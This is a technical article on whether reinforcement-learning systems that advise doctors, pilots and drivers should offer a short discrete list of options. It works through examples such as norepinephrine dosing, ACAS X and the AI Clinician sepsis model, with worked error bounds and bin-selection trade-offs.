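# Discrete options for reinforcement learning systems that advise people

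## Advice, control and the argument for a short list of options

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns which actions earn the most total reward over a sequence of decisions. Its best-known successes, in board games and video games, came from programs that act on their own. RL can also be used in advisory systems, which recommend actions that a person then carries out, changes or rejects. Researchers have built such systems for doctors, pilots and drivers.

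Many of the quantities these systems advise on are continuous, such as the rate at which a pump delivers a drug or the speed of a car. Designers often discretise them, replacing the continuous range with a short list of values or intervals (bins). *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies from intensive care. Sixteen were about drug dosing, and in these the program usually chose among dose ranges instead of exact amounts.

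Designers defend the short list by arguing that it needs less data, it is safer, people can read it, and it leaves the doctor or pilot in charge. These are separate claims, and one can be true of a system when another is not.

### One patient, one drug

Take a patient with septic shock, whose blood pressure has collapsed because of an infection. A nurse runs an infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Every four hours a doctor looks at the patient and decides whether to change the rate.

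The state is whatever the system takes into account at that moment, such as blood pressure, blood lactate, urine output, kidney function and perhaps the current dose. The action is the new infusion rate. Four hours later the patient is in a new state, which depends partly on the dose and partly on chance. The reward is a number that scores how things went. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave their system +10 if the patient survived and −10 if the patient died, with a small adjustment at each step to discourage heavy use of the drugs. People have to choose these numbers, and their choice matters a good deal, as the stroke example below shows.

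A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, except that it can take in more detail about the individual patient. To compare doses, most of these systems estimate a Q-value: the expected total future reward of giving dose *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. In symbols,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

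where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose survival scores +10 and death −10, and ignore discounting and the drug penalty. A Q-value of 4 then corresponds to a 70% chance of survival, and a Q-value of 5 to 75%. If 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute has a Q-value of 4 for this patient and 0.2 has a Q-value of 5, the system recommends 0.2.

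With five possible doses, the program computes five Q-values and picks the dose with the largest. It cannot list every dose in a continuous range, so finding the best one would require a new optimisation at every decision. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, explains that deep Q-networks, a standard method in which a neural network has one output per action, cannot handle continuous actions directly. Other methods avoid the repeated optimisation by learning the policy itself, but Liu and colleagues note that they need more data.

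### Learning and testing on old records

A program can learn a game by trying bad moves, but it can't be allowed to try bad doses on patients, so medical systems mostly use offline RL, which learns a policy from past records only. The records show what state each patient was in, what the doctors gave and what happened next. If doctors rarely gave a particular dose to patients in a given state, the program's estimate for that dose rests on a few cases or on extrapolation, and may be far too high or far too low. Because the program picks the dose with the highest estimate, it tends to pick doses it has overestimated. This is one effect of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations and actions in the records and those met in use. Zou and colleagues counter it with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions that are scarce in the data. The overestimates can still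 be large. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained offline RL systems to choose drugs after a stroke and found that the systems' Q-values overstated the policy's advantage by 5 to 131 times, compared with a separate evaluation.

That separate evaluation is necessary because the new policy has never treated anyone. Off-policy evaluation uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how well it would have done. One common method is weighted importance sampling. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes importance sampling as, in effect, picking out the past patients whose treatment matched what the new policy recommends. For each patient, the method divides the probability that the new policy would have given each dose by the probability that the doctors would have given it, then multiplies these ratios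 over the whole stay to get the patient's weight in the average outcome. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021). The method is misleading when few patients match. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only about one patient in a thousand would match over ten decisions. Rhee had 44,894 patients, with six treatment options and two decisions per patient, but the estimate still carried only about as much information as 94 patients would provide.

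Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the matching. It trains a model to predict the Q-values of a fixed new policy. For every recorded step, the model's target is the reward that followed plus its own current estimate for the next state, assuming the new policy chooses the next action. The analyst refits the model until the estimates settle, then averages them over the patients' starting states. This method uses every record, but the model still has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors seldom gave, and any flaw in the reward carries over into the estimates. Rhee's first results showed an improvement of 0.0101 over the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. The reward in that analysis depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that the patient's condition on arrival could predict, the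 improvement fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The smallest clinically important difference on the same scale is about 0.167, so even the first improvement was small. Subtracting prognosis may also remove some real benefit, but Rhee puts that loss at no more than about 27%, which is too little to change the conclusion.

### Two choices, four combinations

The choice between discrete and continuous actions is separate from the choice between a system that advises a person and one that acts on its own, as in closed-loop control. All four combinations exist, although discussions of safety often assume that a short list of options and a human decision-maker go together.

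| | A person carries out the action | The system carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete actions** | A cockpit system tells the pilot to climb or descend, using one of 16 set advisories | A spacecraft inspects an object using three thrust settings |
| **Continuous actions** | A research model recommends any norepinephrine rate from 0 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute | A spacecraft docks using any thrust within its limits |

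The cockpit system is ACAS X, which recommends manoeuvres when two aircraft are about to collide. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Its engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and computed the best advisory for each situation, working backwards from the moment of collision, rather than learning a policy from flight records. The system still has the same components as the patient example: states, actions, a reward that penalises collisions heavily and unnecessary alerts lightly, and a stored table with a value for every pair of state and advisory.

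The spacecraft examples come from *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), and they give reason to doubt any general rule about whether discrete or continuous actions work better. For inspection, three thrust settings gave the best performance, and increasing the number to 101 made the path smoother but the performance worse. For docking, continuous thrust performed better than every discrete list the researchers tried. Neither task involved a human, so these results concern only discretisation.

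Advising also differs from controlling in a way that has nothing to do with discretisation: people do not always follow advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with an adherence level θ between 0 and 1. The person follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise keeps to their usual practice, so that the policy in force is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

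They prove that even rare departures from the algorithm can make this mixture arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm and the usual practice. For example, an algorithm might recommend leaving a patient's blood pressure low for now because its policy is to add a second drug in four hours. If the doctor follows the first step but refuses the second, the low blood pressure may go untreated. The mixture can also do better than both when the person has information that the algorithm lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode 71% of recommendations. Profitability fell by 5.77% overall, but the overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, for which the algorithm had little historical data.

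### Where the argument comes from

The case for short lists in advisory systems seems to have no founding text. The closest is Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*. They complain that standard RL methods are "highly prescriptive" and leave a doctor little room for judgement, and they propose a set-valued policy, which returns several near-optimal actions instead of one. But the problems they consider already have discrete actions. They argue for offering a choice, and say little about whether to divide a continuous range to do so.

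The rest of the case appears piecemeal in applied papers, usually where the designers justify their action space. Zou and colleagues argue that a seasoned clinician who sees a recommended adjustment of 0.01 mg stops trusting the system. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes household robots that follow sketched instructions, lists three benefits of discrete actions: steadier learning, a "finite, auditable set" of behaviours, and logs that people can read. It gives reduced expressiveness as the drawback. The full case consists of five falsifiable claims.

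### Claim 1: a short list can be learned from limited data

One reason to keep the list of options short is that a system may have too few examples to learn from a long one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes Pinterest's advertising system, which needed to set ten or more weights at once. Training failed to converge when there were far fewer examples than possible actions, and the designers had no simulator to produce more examples. They therefore allowed each weight a few evenly spaced values and grouped related weights together. The grouping was needed because ten weights with five values each still give nearly ten million combinations.

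The main objection is that a list short enough to learn may leave out the best action. Taylor (2023) writes in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that too large a set of actions is slow to learn, while too small a set cannot reach the best performance. The learner also needs enough records of each option in each kind of state, which a short list does not guarantee. In Rhee's stroke data, 58.9% of patients received the most common of the six treatments and 1.7% received the rarest. Discretisation can also discard useful information. If doses of 0.19 and 0.21 fall into separate bins that the learner treats as unrelated, it has to find out from the data that they are nearly the same.

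### Claim 2: each option can be vetted beforehand

Experts can review 16 advisories one by one, but not every possible climb rate. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists all the advisories, along with a "clear of conflict" message for when no action is needed. A finite list also makes it easy to block certain options in certain circumstances. ACAS X discourages descents near the ground. A filter in Rhee's system checked its recommendations against clinical guidelines and caught the 6% that broke them.

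However, whether an option is safe depends on the state in which it is recommended. "Descend" is good advice when the other aircraft is above but dangerous when it is below. A doctor can quickly confirm that 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute is a legitimate dose of norepinephrine, but that doesn't show which patients will get it. The vetting therefore has to cover the rule that matches options to states, and the number of states matters far more for this than the number of options. Rhee's model describes a stroke patient with 421 variables, whereas ACAS X describes a vertical encounter with only five: the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Even so, its developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X against simulations, flew 279 scripted encounters with the version for large aircraft, and then ran a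 nine-month trial in ordinary airspace.

### Claim 3: people can understand and carry out the options

The best support for this claim comes from aviation. Katz and colleagues report that designers keep the manoeuvres simple so that pilots can understand and execute them under stress. Some rival methods compute a precise avoidance path, which a pilot may be unable to fly. Each advisory also allows a range of responses. "Descend at 1,500 feet per minute" means at least that fast, and the pilot chooses the exact rate. A short list of options may also make advice easier to explain. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that it is especially hard to see how a different choice would have turned out when the choices form a continuous spectrum. The article also describes a method for generating such explanations, so the difficulty may not be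 permanent.

However, a designer can get readable advice without discrete learning. A system can compute a dose of 0.1873 and display 0.19, or the nearest setting on the pump. Zou's sceptical clinician objects to recommendations that are too fine to matter, and rounding addresses much of that objection.

A list can also produce advice that is easy to read but hard to follow. Some systems that advise drivers how to smooth out traffic choose from a set of evenly spaced speeds and hold each one for a fixed time to suit human reactions. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, tested this approach on 16 people in a driving simulator and found the advice jerky and difficult to follow. Their own system, which adds a learned correction to the basic advice, did up to 40% better on a measure combining speed and steadiness. They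 also changed the reward and adapted the advice to individual drivers, so the gain does not isolate the effect of discrete speeds. An earlier paper on the same problem, *PeRP* (2023), advises on speed because people find it easier to follow than acceleration, which suggests that the choice of quantity may matter as much as dividing it into steps.

### Claim 4: choosing among the options leaves authority with the person

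This claim holds only if the system offers more than one option, which a discrete system need not do. ACAS X has a list of 16 advisories but shows the pilot only one at a time, and pilots' procedures give that advisory priority over instructions from air traffic control. A collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why a clear rule matters. The pilots of one had followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with the advisory from TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. So in the clearest example of discrete advice, the pilot controls the aircraft but has little discretion about which way to go.

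When a system offers several options, whoever builds the list has already made part of the decision. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they chose which burning patch of forest to put out. The system blocked the patches that it rated poorly. With the best setting, players scored about 30% better than they did alone and about 2% better than the AI did alone. This is good evidence that a shortlist can improve decisions, at least in a simple game. But it does little to show that people keep authority over the decision, because the players could not choose a blocked patch even if they had a reason to.

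The main objection is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to accept bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. A doctor who picks from three doses may never ask whether the patient needs a different drug. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its human factors guidance that users cannot stay aware of a system passively and need meaningful tasks. Picking from a list might be such a task, or people might click the top entry out of habit. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by measuring concordance, the share of decisions in which a person's choice matches the recommendation, because both good advice and uncritical acceptance raise it.

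People can also give an algorithm's advice too little weight. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research on algorithm aversion, a general preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, and report that giving people some control over the output reduced it. A list of options might therefore make people more willing to use a system, though not necessarily better at using it.

### Claim 5: errors are limited and deployment is simpler

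If the highest dose on the list is 0.5, the system cannot recommend 5. The person is a second safeguard, because they have to accept the advice before anything happens. Installation can be easier too. ACAS X replaced the complicated rules of TCAS with a table of numbers, and manufacturers can update the system by loading a new table.

The cap on doses is real, but it doesn't depend on discretisation. A continuous system can also have a maximum, and Zou's continuous model has the same one, 0.5. A cap also doesn't prevent harm from a permitted dose given to the wrong patient, or from a series of small errors in the same direction. A coarse list adds error whenever the right dose falls between two entries.

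The human safeguard also makes the system harder to test, because its performance depends on what people do with the advice. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. The developers of ACAS X had to model how long pilots take to react, and approval required training and procedures for pilots and controllers as well as tests of the equipment. They could test the whole arrangement in simulation, using encounter models built from nine months of radar tracks. Intensive care has no simulator of comparable quality. Liu and colleagues found that none of the RL systems in their review had been tested in a prospective trial, so the main evidence came from the records of past patients.

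## A worked example: one drug, five doses

In this invented example, a designer wants to reduce the possible norepinephrine infusion rates to a short list. The rate can be anything from 0 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The designer divides this range into five bins, each 0.1 wide, and uses the midpoint of each bin as its dose, so the system can recommend 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45. The numbers are invented too, but the example shows how to work out what is lost by using a short list and how long the list should be.

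### What the missing doses cost

No dose in the range is more than 0.05 away from a midpoint, which is half the width of a bin. Whether that matters depends on how steeply the outcome changes with the dose. Let Q*(s,a) be the Q-value of dose *a* in state *s* when the system chooses the best dose from the full range at every later decision. Assume that this value changes by at most *L* per unit of dose:

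$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)| \le L\,|a-b|$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The bound on the loss follows in three steps, where *w* is the width of a bin and γ is the discount factor.

1. In any state, the midpoint nearest to the best dose is at most w/2 away. Giving that midpoint once, and then going back to the full range, loses at most Lw/2.
2. The system can't go back to the full range, so it loses something at later decisions too. Let Δ be the largest shortfall, over all states, of the best midpoints-only policy against the best unrestricted one. From the next decision onwards the loss is at most Δ, which discounting reduces to γΔ.
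3. The total loss is therefore at most Lw/2 + γΔ. This holds in every state, including the one with the largest shortfall, so Δ ≤ Lw/2 + γΔ. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{Lw}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for systems that plan for the worst case among several plausible models. That bound covers only the losses after the first decision, and adding Lw/2 for the first decision gives the formula above.

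Suppose L = 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The highest possible discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. With five bins, the bound is 2 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 1.0, or a tenth of that maximum. With ten bins, the bound falls to 0.5.

This is a worst case, and the true loss may be far smaller. If the Q-value has a rounded peak and falls by 2(a − a\*)² away from the best dose *a\**, its slope never exceeds 2 within the range, so the bound is still 1.0. But a dose 0.05 from the peak lowers the Q-value by only 0.005. The same three steps then give a total loss of at most 0.05, so five doses are plenty for such a drug.

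The bound fails when there is a toxicity threshold. Suppose the benefit rises by 2 per unit of dose up to 0.22, where the drug becomes toxic and the value drops too steeply for any moderate L to cover. The nearest midpoint to 0.22 is 0.25, which is toxic. The best safe option is 0.15, which loses 0.14 at a single decision, more than the 0.1 the bound allowed. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (2014) shows that the loss shrinks to nothing as the grid gets finer, provided that costs and state changes vary continuously with the action. But without a limit on the slope, it is hard to say how fine the grid must be. In practice nobody knows L, which has to cover the dose's effects on all later rewards as well as the immediate one.

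### How many doses the records can support

If precision were all that mattered, the designer would use hundreds of bins. The trouble is that the system has to estimate the value of each one from past patients. Consider a single decision, with *n* records of similar patients spread evenly over *K* bins. Let *R* be the range of doses and σ the standard deviation of outcomes among patients who got the same dose. Each bin has n/K records, so its average outcome has a standard error of σ√(K/n). Adding the largest possible loss of precision gives

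$$E(K) = \frac{LR}{2K} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

The first term falls as K grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of bins:

$$K = \left(\frac{LR}{\sigma}\right)^{2/3} n^{1/3}$$

With L = 2 and R = 0.5, LR is 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula gives about 5 bins for 25 records and about 9 for 200.

| Bins | Lost precision | Total error, 25 records | Total error, 200 records |
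|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.056 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

With 200 records, anything from 5 to 20 bins works about equally well, so a designer who prefers five because people can read them loses very little. But 20 bins would be a mistake with only 25 records.

The same cube-root rule applies when a system learns by trial and error. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, explains the trade-off for a single continuous choice, and *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (2020) solves it for deciding how much patrol effort to spend on each of several targets. In that paper, the number of levels under the best spacing grows as L^(2/3) n^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

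At the best K, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many records. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2022) cites a classic result that no method can guarantee a faster rate if all we know about a curve is that its slope is bounded. If the curve's second derivative is also bounded, the best rate improves to n^(−2/5), and it can improve further if the general formula of the curve is known. Bins are therefore a reasonable choice when the designer knows little about how the drug works, but fitting a curve can give a smaller error from the same records when the designer knows that the response is smooth.

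The formula is a rule of thumb, and it is optimistic in several ways. It leaves out the system's tendency to pick doses it has overestimated, and it assumes that patients are spread evenly over the options, which was not true of Rhee's stroke data. Errors also build up over a series of decisions. Lu and colleagues show that if each round of updating the Q-values is off by at most η, the final values can be off by as much as η/(1 − γ), which is ten times η here.

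### Where to put the cuts

Equal-width bins, like the five in the example, guarantee that every dose is close to some option. But if most patients got doses below 0.1, the upper bins will be nearly empty.

Quantile bins fix this by putting the same number of records in each bin, as the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system, does for its non-zero doses. But they are less precise at rarely used doses. Suppose the cuts fall at 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.16. The top bin, which is likely to contain the sickest patients, then runs from 0.16 to 0.5. Its midpoint can be 0.17 away from the best dose, so a single decision can lose 0.34 instead of 0.1.

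*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) directly compares quantile bins with equal-width bins in robotics. The robots were trained to imitate demonstrations, which is not RL but raises the same question about bins. On a set of simulated tasks, they succeeded 49.8% of the time with quantile bins and 27.1% with equal-width bins. But a technique that sharpens the model's preferences among actions raised the equal-width figure to 49.2%, so closing most of the gap did not require better bin boundaries.

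Experts can also choose the cuts. A pharmacologist who knows about the threshold at 0.22 can put a boundary there, so that no bin mixes safe and toxic doses, and can pick values that the pump accepts. The quality of the bins depends on the expert's knowledge, so this method won't reveal a threshold that nobody suspected.

Another approach is to learn the options from what people did. In AQuaDem, a method from Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, a neural network proposes K candidate actions Ψ₁(s), ..., Ψ_K(s) for each state. Training minimises

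$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \Psi_k(s) - a \rVert^2}{T}\right)$$

averaged over the demonstrated actions *a*. The loss is low as long as at least one candidate is close to what the person did, so different candidates can specialise in different habits. If some doctors would give this patient 0.1 and others 0.3, the list can contain both, whereas ordinary imitation would average them to 0.2. The setting T needs care. If it is too high, the candidates all drift towards the average, and if it is too low, some of them can end up at actions that nobody took. The best action may also be missing from the list if no demonstrator used it.

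Another weakness of learned options is that they may be accurate only on average, across the situations the experts met, whereas ordinary bins keep every action within a fixed distance of its representative. Cao and Xie (2026) make this point in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* and prove that a learned list with a small average error can still lead to large losses, because the policy may jump between distant actions when the state changes slightly.

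Finally, the options can be changes from the current dose: down 0.1, down 0.05, hold, up 0.05, up 0.1. Five options then reach many different doses over time, and no single recommendation can change the dose by more than 0.1. But a patient on 0.05 who suddenly needs 0.45 gets there only at the fourth decision, 12 hours after the first if the doctor reviews the dose every four hours. The error bound above also doesn't apply, because the system can't always pick the nearest midpoint straight away.

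### A bin's value is an average

The error bound treats 0.25 as a dose whose value the system could learn. But the records in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 are of patients who got 0.21, 0.24 or 0.29, and the system pools them. What it learns is

$$\hat{Q}(s,\text{bin}) \approx \sum_{a \in \text{bin}} p(a \mid s,\text{bin})\, Q(s,a)$$

where *p* is how often doctors gave each dose within the bin to patients in that state.

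Suppose four in five of these patients got 0.21, which has a value of 6, and the rest got 0.29, which is toxic and has a value of 3. The bin's estimated value is then 5.4. If the next bin down is worth 5, the system chooses the upper bin and recommends its midpoint, 0.25. Nobody in the records got that dose, and it is above the toxicity threshold. More records would make the 5.4 estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't be the value of 0.25. Cao and Xie prove a corresponding result for systems that imitate experts. Training on bins captures the average effect of the original actions, but the system then carries out one representative action, and more data doesn't remove the mismatch. They also show when the mismatch stays manageable over a long series of decisions, which requires that small errors die out over time and that the policy varies smoothly with the state.

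The average also depends on who chose the doses. Doctors may have given 0.29 to patients who looked worse in ways the records don't capture, and a hospital with different dosing habits would get a different value for the same bin.

This affects how to display the advice. If the screen shows "0.2 to 0.3" and the doctor picks a dose within that range the same way earlier doctors did, 5.4 is the right estimate. The problem arises only when the system replaces the range with its midpoint. Showing a range makes most sense when the doses in it are interchangeable. *Jump Interval-Learning for Individualized Decision Making* (2021) builds on this idea with a rule that returns a range of doses for each patient and lets the decision maker choose within it according to side effects or what the patient can afford.

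### Several settings at once

With K bins for each of *d* settings, there are K^d combinations. Two drugs with five doses each make 25 combinations, and six drugs make 15,625. One ventilator study had 26,880 combinations of settings. Dividing 200 patients evenly among 25 combinations leaves only eight for each. The rate that Shi and colleagues give becomes n^(−1/(2+d)) for a function of *d* variables with a limited slope, so halving the error takes 16 times as many records with two variables and 256 times as many with six.

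A common remedy is to score each setting separately and average the scores:

$$Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_d) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} U_i(s,a_i)$$

The system then has K × d scores to learn instead of K^d. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (Beeson, Ireland and Montana, 2024) describes another advantage when the system learns from old records. A combination that nobody tried may consist of individual settings that people did try, so the records still provide some evidence for estimating its value.

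However, their argument assumes that the true values add up in the same way, and drugs often interact. For example, two drugs might each be given at a low or a high dose. Giving both at the low dose is worth 4, and giving just one at the high dose is worth 6. Giving both at the high dose is dangerous and worth only 1, so doctors never do it and the records contain no cases that would show the harm. From the other three combinations, the system learns that each increase adds 2, so it predicts 8 for two high doses and recommends them.

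### What simulated control tasks show

Researchers have compared discrete and continuous actions most thoroughly on simulated robots, where a program can run millions of trials. The usual continuous method learns the mean and spread of a bell curve over actions. Tang and Agrawal (2019), in *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*, replaced the bell curve with separate probabilities for a set of bins in each dimension and got better results, especially on complex tasks. One reason is that a bell curve has only one peak. In a toy problem whose reward had two peaks, four of five bell-curve policies got stuck below the best reward, while every discrete policy reached it and covered both peaks. Between 7 and 15 bins per dimension worked best, because fewer made control too crude and more made learning noisier.

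Later, Seyde and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, scored each action dimension separately and used only the largest and smallest actions, and still learned capable policies on a variety of tasks. This is not very surprising, because the fastest way to move a joint is often full force one way and then the other. Clinicians would not dose norepinephrine by switching between extremes. A follow-up, *Growing Q-Networks* (2024), starts with coarse actions to make exploration easier and adds finer ones later, because coarse actions can limit the final performance.

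Of the older results, AQuaDem is the most relevant to short lists because it used only ten options. Its tasks involved a simulated hand with at least 24 dimensions, for which even two values per dimension would make more than 16 million combinations. Learning from 25 human demonstrations, it did far better than the continuous methods at opening a door, turning a pen and hammering. It did poorly at moving a ball to changing positions, and reached 50% success there only after separate tuning and more practice. On another set of tasks, with five dimensions, a uniform grid with two values per dimension did about as well as AQuaDem, but performance fell with three values and fell further with five.

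Results from 2026 also mostly favour discrete actions, but suggest that discretisation itself is not the main reason. In *RN-D*, Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 41 bins per dimension and an improved network, and matched the best alternative with 1.3 to 1.9 times less practice. Most of the gain disappeared when they kept the bins but trained the policy with the kind of objective that continuous methods use. Performance was often stable between 11 and 101 bins and tended to get worse with very many bins.

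*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) tested a rule meant to add bins only where the estimated values were high. The rule made no difference, because the average values of the nine bins were so close together that it added all of them anyway. Starting with few bins did help. On a four-legged walking task, runs that began with three bins scored 927 on average, while runs that began with all nine averaged 818, because two of those five runs failed.

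Yi and colleagues' robots made errors because they chose each part of a movement independently, so they could combine pieces of two good movements into a bad one, much as in the two-drug example. Lack of precision was not the cause, as each dimension had 512 bins. When the model refined its choices over several steps, discrete actions succeeded 53.9% of the time and continuous ones 52.7%.

These experiments are good evidence that discretisation can make learning easier. They are weaker evidence for a list short enough for a doctor to read, since they used 41 or 512 values per dimension. Most of the learners could also practise freely or copy good demonstrations. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) is closer to the medical case, because its systems learned only from fixed records. With 256 divisions, its discrete method was competitive, but a continuous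 method whose actions were rounded to the same grid afterwards had a higher average return. The paper also notes that a small change in a discrete policy can switch it to an entirely different action, whereas a continuous policy changes smoothly.

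## The AI Clinician: sepsis treatment reduced to 25 dose combinations

The AI Clinician is probably the best-known attempt to turn continuous drug doses into a short list of recommendations. It advises on treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, so doctors usually start with intravenous fluids to increase blood volume, then add vasopressors such as norepinephrine if the pressure stays too low. When fluids alone no longer work, the patient has septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients at that stage die in hospital.

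Excess fluid builds up in the body and can contribute to organ failure, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about what pressure to aim for and how to balance the two treatments, so practice varies widely. An algorithm might be able to learn from those differences which choices work best.

### From patient records to recommended doses

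Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the system from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They trained it on 80% of these admissions, in five steps.

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. For each step they averaged or added up the readings for 48 variables, such as heart rate, urine output and the treatments given.
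2. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group is a state, so the system treats any two patients in the same group as identical. Death and discharge are two further states.
3. They reduced each treatment to five levels, one for zero and four quantile bins for everything else, which gives 25 combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted how many patients moved to each other state over the next four hours, and turned the counts into probabilities.
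5. They used these probabilities to work out the best combination for each state.

| Level | Fluids, millilitres per four hours | Vasopressor, micrograms per kilogram per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The last step uses a method called policy iteration. It starts with a random policy and calculates *V*, the expected future reward from each state under that policy. It then gives every combination a Q-value,

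$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after combination *a*. In each state the policy switches to the combination with the highest Q-value, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes. The reward *R* is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days, −100 if the patient dies, and zero until then. The discount factor γ is 0.99. When the system recommends a bin, it gives the median dose in that bin.

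### Thin data for most combinations

With 750 states and 25 combinations, the system has 18,750 values to estimate. The 13,666 training patients had about 14 steps each, or roughly 197,000 in all, which averages between ten and eleven per value. But doctors don't spread their choices evenly. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues found that doctors in a similar set of records gave no vasopressor in 74% of four-hour steps. If that rate holds for an average state, which has about 263 steps, only about 68 of them involve a vasopressor, and these are divided among 20 combinations, or about three each.

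An invented example shows the danger of relying on few patients. Suppose 40 patients in some state got combination A, and half moved to a state worth 70 and half to a state worth 30. A's Q-value is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Only six patients got combination B, and five of them moved to the better state, so B scores 62.7 and the system recommends it. If two of those five had moved to the worse state instead, A and B would have tied.

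The designers tried to limit this problem by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times and restricting the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They reported that doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and presented this as evidence that the system avoids rare decisions. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less, which is 13 records or fewer in a state of average size.

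The finite list helps here because the designers could count the records behind every option and remove those with the fewest. With continuous doses, they would have needed some other measure of how unusual a dose was. However, an option with only six records would still pass the exclusion rule.

### The original results

The designers built 500 versions of the system, each with a different clustering, and used weighted importance sampling to compare them on the remaining Boston patients. They chose the version with the highest lower confidence bound, then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy. The system recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

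These values can be converted into mortality rates. If stays in the other hospitals were about as long as those in Boston, discounting reduces a survivor's +100 to about 86. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the true figure of 16.4%, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. It is very unlikely that adjusting two treatments could prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, so there is reason to doubt the evaluation method.

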